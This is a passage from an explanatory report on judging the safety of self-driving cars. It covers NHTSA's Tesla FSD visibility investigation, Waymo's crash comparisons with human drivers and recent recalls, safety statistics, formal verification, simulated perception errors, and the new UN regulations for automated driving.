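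The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency was also looking into six more recent incidents that might be related.

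### The request for Tesla's documents

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, alert the driver and disengage.

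Several requests concern the trade-off in the table above. NHTSA asks for the alarm thresholds for two versions of the degradation detector and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks for the size of each training set and the number of examples with fog, glare and dust. These requests suggest that the detector is a trained classifier. If so, it could fail on kinds of fog that were rare in its training data, just as the driving network could.

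In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying but real ones easier to miss. The agency also asks whether 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, are accurate, including one in which Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

### Tesla's position

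Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), which covers a separate investigation into traffic violations. Musk argues for using only cameras on the grounds that conflicting sensors confuse the system, which he considers more dangerous than relying on one type of sensor, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated.

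The argument has some merit, since an undamaged lidar didn't help the equal-weights policy that Tao and colleagues tested. But a monitor can detect that sensors disagree without identifying which one is right. The disagreement alone is a reason to slow down, and a car with only cameras doesn't get that warning.

Tesla has also announced technical improvements. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, mentions Tesla's April 2025 statement that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. This could help if the image loses detail in later processing, but it can't recover detail that the sensor never recorded, and glare is only one of the conditions in these crashes. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the version that Tesla began releasing to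 early users in November 2026 handles speed better in bad weather and monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving modes.

The investigation was apparently still open on 5 December 2026, when the Chinese article described it. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026), published after a crash in October, includes a timeline whose latest entry on the case is the March upgrade.

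### What crash records can show

A car's logs can show whether FSD was engaged, how fast the car was going, when an alert appeared and whether the software was tracking the vehicle ahead. For these crashes, this data is enough to support NHTSA's concern that warnings came late or not at all.

The same records usually can't show why the network missed the vehicle. Glare may have hidden it completely, or it may have been faintly visible in a form that was rare in the training data. The network may also have detected the vehicle but discarded the detection because its score was below a threshold. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to rerun the scene with the original camera data and the exact software version, reducing the glare or making the vehicle clearer. NHTSA has asked for video and logs, but a recording of what the car did is only the starting point for such a test.

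Nine crashes also don't give a crash rate. NHTSA asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating crash rates in fog would require the mileage that FSD and human drivers each drove in fog. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out that redactions in the federal records further limit what the public can learn.

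### Braking for nothing

Teslas have also made the opposite error of reacting to a hazard that wasn't there. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened an inquiry covering an estimated 416,000 cars after 354 complaints of what drivers call phantom braking, in which a car brakes suddenly for no visible reason while a driver-assistance system is on.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the case on 29 June 2026, which by then covered 695,000 cars and 25,900 reported incidents. Typically, a car at motorway speed lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency found no collisions. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the closure on 2 July, the day NHTSA sent Tesla its questions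 about poor visibility.

In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, although the number of complaints had also risen and fallen with press coverage. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that this did not rule out a defect.

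Some of Tesla's data on phantom braking coincided with its 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Without radar to confirm that the road is empty, the system has to distinguish shadows from obstacles using camera images alone. Engineers can reduce false braking by improving the network, which may also reduce missed obstacles, or by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes, which tends to increase missed obstacles. Complaints about false braking can fall in either case, so a drop in complaints doesn't show whether the car is missing more obstacles. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla about every FSD update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including its effect on missed detections.

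### What the car can do after an alarm

The mildest response is to slow down, which shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time to detect what is ahead. If the traffic behind has room, slowing down for a false alarm does little harm. The car can also stop, preferably off the road, since a stationary car in a foggy motorway lane is itself a hazard. It can switch to a simpler controller that only keeps the lane and a safe distance, provided that this controller doesn't depend on the failing camera. Or it can hand over to the driver.

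A handover takes time because the driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, work out what is wrong and then act. Suppose this takes three seconds, that the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and that fog limits the view to 100 metres. The stopping distance is

distance = v · t + v² / (2 · 6)

where v is the speed and t the delay before braking. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a computer that reacts in half a second stops within 15 + 75 = 90 metres. The driver needs 90 + 75 = 165 metres and hits whatever is standing at the edge of the fog. At 20 metres per second, the driver needs only 60 + 33 = 93 metres. A car that slows down before handing over therefore gives its driver a much better chance, while an alert one second before impact is almost useless.

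Three seconds is optimistic for a driver who has stopped paying attention. Digital Trends describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this. Tesla monitors drivers with a cabin camera, but its manual says the monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research on how quickly FSD users react. Even an alert driver may see no further than the camera in fog.

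### A safety filter for drones

A system can place a safety filter around the policy instead of giving up control. *AutoAgent0* (2026) does this for driving by adding a recovery program to an unchanged driving network and using rules to check which proposed actions may reach the controls.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two filters in a simulation of delivery drones with unreliable satellite positions. A learned policy kept the drones apart by slowing them down, speeding them up or keeping their speed the same. Both filters first worked out the most dangerous traffic situation that the faulty positions allowed. One then overrode any action that would reduce a calculated safety margin too quickly. The other left the policy in charge but gave it the dangerous situation as input, so the policy could treat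 two drones that appeared 180 metres apart as only 96 metres apart.

Overriding the actions barely helped. Correcting the input reduced the number of times drones came within 100 metres of each other from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, averaged over many levels of degradation. Zongo and Wei explain that the override looked only one second ahead and disrupted multi-step manoeuvres the policy had learned. However, engineers can prove certain properties of the override's rule without understanding the policy. Correcting the input is only as safe as the policy's response to the corrected input, and the filter would fail if the drones' headings were also wrong, because it assumes they are right.

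With a perfect satellite signal, the corrected input raised close encounters from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. Over 100 runs that is about eight encounters instead of two, so chance may account for part of the difference, but a policy that reacts to dangers that aren't there can plausibly create real ones. The filter is always on because the drone doesn't measure how bad its signal is. A monitor could switch it on only when the signal deteriorates, but somebody would have to choose the threshold for switching.

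## Judging safety without understanding the network

Monitors and filters limit the harm a faulty network can do, but somebody still has to decide whether the car is safe enough for the road. People disagree about whether this decision requires knowing what the network relies on or whether a good driving record is enough.

According to Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), said driverless cars "should be judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles", not by a viral video or an isolated incident. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he adds that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew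 how it worked, because it evidently worked. Examiners also license human drivers by watching them drive. The available explanations of networks are often poor, since some heat maps look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand from the start, because an explanation added afterwards may not match what the model computes. Such models do well on tables of data, such as criminal records, but none is known to drive from camera images as well as a neural network does. For cars, the best argument for understandable models is that a safety record covers only the conditions it was collected in. A car that stops for brake lights instead of red lights can have an excellent record in busy traffic. Such a fault is also more widespread than one human driver's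 bad habit, because every car with the same software has it.

### Miles without a death

How long must a record be? Suppose deaths happen independently, at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of no deaths in n miles is

e^(−λn)

If λn is 3, this is about 0.05. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a death, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a common figure for American drivers, the fleet needs

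n = 3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. If one person dies along the way, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the fleet needs about 435 million miles. The human figure also varies. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and the upper figure would reduce the 275 million to about 214 million.

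Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to the target. But the calculation requires a count of deaths, and the company's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths alone.

Differences in crash rates can be detected sooner for common types of crash than for rare ones. In reply to some critics' objection that a few hundred million miles is tiny compared with the trillions Americans drive each year, Waymo rightly points out that the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller fleet. It depends on how many crashes that fleet has had and how large the difference in crash rates is. A comparison with human drivers in a single large city is therefore about as precise as one with drivers in the whole country.

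### What updates and new cities do to the evidence

The formula assumes that λ never changes, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death and then receives a retrained network. After another 10 million miles without a death, the new network's record shows only that its rate is below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human figure. Adding the old miles is reasonable only if the new network drives much like the old one. An engineer can read which lines changed in ordinary software, but retraining can change every parameter slightly. Codevilla and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data drove noticeably differently when only the random seed changed.

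Waymo combines all its software versions in one figure. It points out that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare, and that researchers have long combined different makers' braking systems in the same way. These are fair reasons for combining versions to measure the fleet's overall effect, but they don't show that the latest version is safe. Waymo relies on separate checks before each release for that.

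A new city raises the same problem. In Austin, an early comparison put Waymo's crash rate at 3.6 per million miles and the human rate at 3.48. But Waymo's figure came from only two crashes in a little over half a million miles. Its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high, so the comparison could not show whether Waymo was safer than human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and its rate of injury crashes was 84 per cent below its human benchmark.

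### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo's own comparison covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in the first three rows of this table follow from the company's percentages and numbers of avoided crashes.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82 |
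| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82 |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93 |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | −86 |

The Waymo crash data come from reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and include crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The comparison leaves out motorways.

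A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The count of three serious crashes is consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine, and even nine would be 85 per cent below the human figure.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and kept the 159 where they answered yes or maybe. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent interval 60 to 75).

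How the cities are weighted hardly affects this result. Teoh and colleagues weighted the cities' human rates by how far people drove in each. Weighting them by Waymo's mileage instead gives a reduction of about 67 per cent.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the IIHS data, but this is weak evidence that it is safer than human drivers. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

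### Objections to the comparison

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, complains that crash data on autonomous vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that the federal data needs improving, and their own results depend on their judgement of which crashes were reportable. They call their method conservative because police were involved in only 68 per cent of the crashes they judged reportable. But police were also involved in 16 per cent of the much larger group they judged not reportable. Counting every crash with police involvement gives about 180 crashes instead of 159. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its reduction relative to human drivers would be about 64 per cent instead of 68 per cent, which would still support the conclusion that Waymos are safer.

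The choice of human benchmark makes more difference. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.87. Much of the remaining gap is presumably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, while the figure from Teoh and colleagues covers the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is reasonable in principle, but it greatly affects the comparison, since Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below 6.71 and 64 per cent below 1.87.

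Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since nobody inside can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28 per cent of driverless cars' more severe crashes injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The figure was 44 per cent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags opened fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reply, and it makes the airbag figures more trustworthy than the injury figures.

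The remaining objections concern what the cars are compared with. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. About half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, so the two groups may have driven on different kinds of streets. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate lower than humans' does not make a deployment "safe". In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

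Other companies publish too little mileage data to calculate their crash rates. Jang therefore compared the types of crash, which doesn't require mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Excluding the largest operator gave a similar but very uncertain figure. This method shows how the mix of crashes differs between driverless cars and human drivers, but the result would be the same for a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type.

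Jang's work also reveals a weakness in the crash reports, which the operators write. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but a language model that read the accounts recognised this in only 7 of them.

### Recalls despite a good average

While Waymo's average was improving, its cars repeatedly made mistakes that most drivers would know to avoid. In late 2025, Austin's school district listed 19 times they had illegally passed stopped school buses, once while a pupil was still in the road. Waymo updated the software that November, but BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district counted at least five more violations afterward. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed.

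On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a 40-mile-an-hour road. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the software might detect standing water on faster roads and slow down but not stop. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect.

Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that another recall followed because Waymo's cars had driven into closed motorway construction zones at least 13 times. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall filings, says that cars again entered closed motorway lanes, eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November.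 California then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's motorways, and Waymo stopped using motorways elsewhere in the country. On 19 November, it filed a recall covering 4,488 cars. The company was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

A second recall filed that day followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and once the junction looked clear, the car drove off and hit another vehicle. The software did not keep applying the instruction while the officer was out of sight. The CoinRun agent made a similar mistake when it hit a buzzsaw that an enemy had briefly hidden.

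None of the 24 reported entries into closed motorways or lanes could have worsened the crash figures above, because those figures leave out motorways and Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn cases. Driving past a school bus also doesn't add to a crash count unless the car hits someone. A system can therefore have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault. People found these faults by watching what the cars did in particular situations.

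The failures recurred after an update, which suggests that the first fixes were too narrow. The public accounts do not show whether the cause was a learned shortcut, a map, a hand-written rule or something else. They are clearer evidence of the need to understand the whole system than of the need to examine the inside of a network.

Researchers can also look for such faults before deployment by giving a car a driving test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they examined and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. The researchers didn't need to understand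 the system to find them, but a test can only reveal faults in the situations it includes.

### Proving something about a network

Formal verification replaces a sample of tests with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set. A typical property concerns one recorded image x and all images that differ from it by at most ε in each pixel:

S(x′) > 0.5 for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

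S is again the network's braking score, and the car brakes when S is above 0.5. There are far too many such images to test one by one, so the verifier calculates with ranges instead of single values.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and let ε be 0.1. Its two hidden units and its output are

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

S = h₁ − h₂

One input lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. Adding the ranges puts h₁ between 0.8 and 1.2, and subtracting them puts h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The lowest possible S therefore appears to be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is too low to prove that the car always brakes.

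But the car does always brake. The calculation combined the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single input produces both. Since x₁ is never smaller than x₂ here, S is exactly 2x₂, which is at least 0.6. Better verifiers track how the hidden units depend on the same inputs. They can also split the problem into separate cases for a unit being on or off. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could give about 10¹⁵. In a deep network the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, which leaves more units undecided.

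Proofs are most useful when a network's inputs are few and meaningful. In 2017, researchers at Stanford verified properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 hidden units and only five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. One property was that if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a sharp right turn. The proof covers a range of encounters, so it is directly relevant to safety.

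By 2025, the annual competition for verification programs included image networks with more than 100 million parameters. But the permitted changes to the images were very small, and the programs still ran out of time on many problems with much smaller networks. Vision-language-action models often have billions of parameters.

A proof might cover changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each pixel, while fog can lighten a dark car by 100. Researchers could instead describe fog by a formula with a single number for its thickness and prove that the self-driving car brakes at every thickness up to some limit. Real fog may differ from the formula, though, and the proof would not cover those differences.

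A proof about pixel changes also can't rule out a shortcut. Suppose a network brakes for the brake lights ahead and ignores the red signal. If small changes to the image never hide the brake lights, the verifier can correctly prove that the car brakes under all of those changes. Even a planner that ignores its cameras would pass every check of this kind, because changing the pixels can't change its output. To exclude the shortcut, the property would have to cover all images of a red signal with no car ahead, and nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values those are.

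### Simulated perception errors

Realistic camera, lidar and radar data is slow to generate, so developers who test a planner in simulation often imitate the mistakes of perception instead. If W is the true list of objects around the car, a perception error model produces

perceived world = W + E

where E might move a cyclist by half a metre, label a lorry as a car or leave out a pedestrian. The planner then drives on the basis of the perceived world. Developers estimate how often each error occurs by comparing a real perception system's output with carefully labelled recordings. The errors should depend on distance, on the type of object and on what is hiding it.

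They should also depend on time. Suppose perception misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames, and the car processes ten frames a second. If each miss is independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian for a whole second is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Real misses tend to come in runs, because glare or a parked van lasts longer than a tenth of a second. If each miss has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, the probability is

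0.1 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.039

or about one in 26. Both models miss the same share of frames, but a simulation based on the first would almost never include the error most likely to kill someone.

The usual accuracy scores for perception are also a poor guide to which errors matter. Researchers have constructed perception errors that barely lower those scores but make a planner fail in the CARLA simulator.

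An error model can't show what perception will do in conditions missing from the recordings used to build it. If nobody recorded a police officer disappearing behind traffic, the model may have no realistic error for that case. The method also requires perception to pass a list of objects to the planner. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering has no such list, so its developers have to generate images to test it, and any unrealistic regularity in those images can make the results misleading.

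Simulation can still provide useful evidence on known dangers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused these crashes, so the test provides little evidence about mistakes that only a neural network would make.

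### What standards and laws ask

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A safety case can combine road records, simulation, proofs and explanations, so regulators can ask for one without taking a side in the dispute.

Voluntary engineering standards set out what a safety argument should cover. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. Developers who follow it identify the conditions that trigger these hazards and search for unknown ones, so it is mainly about robustness. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and covers training data in more detail, including how developers specify, collect and check it. It includes explainability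 as one of several properties that can support a safety argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics it must address, including machine learning, but sets no test that a vehicle must pass. A developer can follow all three standards without being able to identify which features led to each of a network's decisions.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Manufacturers must have an independently audited system for managing safety, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, monitor the cars after release and record safety data on board. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers' simulators and other test environments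 must meet strict credibility criteria.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) explains that the required standard is a competent and careful human driver. This is more demanding than the average used in the crash comparisons, which includes drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo tests its software against a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

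According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the work said the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach suits a technology that no fixed test could cover, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever assesses the safety case.

Bennett Jones reports that the rules bar a vehicle from relying on a system that modifies itself by learning on the road. According to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained network is a new version, which developers must validate and have assessed again before they install it under the UN's existing rules on software updates.

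The new rules were probably not yet in force in early December 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected them to take effect in January 2027, although WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had said they would do so about a month after the vote. Countries that apply Regulation 185 will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same requirements under a separate agreement without mutual recognition.

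The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They also require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports from the road. The European Commission (2025) explains that EU law can adopt UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules.

The United States has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own cars, with NHTSA investigating defects and overseeing recalls afterwards. Questions about training data can therefore come very late. In the Tesla investigation, crashes in fog and glare had already happened when NHTSA asked how many examples of those conditions the company had used. Teoh and colleagues point out that no national rule requires operators to report their mileage.

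GlobalAutoRegs describes plans for at least two rounds of amendments to the UN rules, with final drafts due by January 2029. It also notes that the forum has received comments about the use of AI in vehicles.
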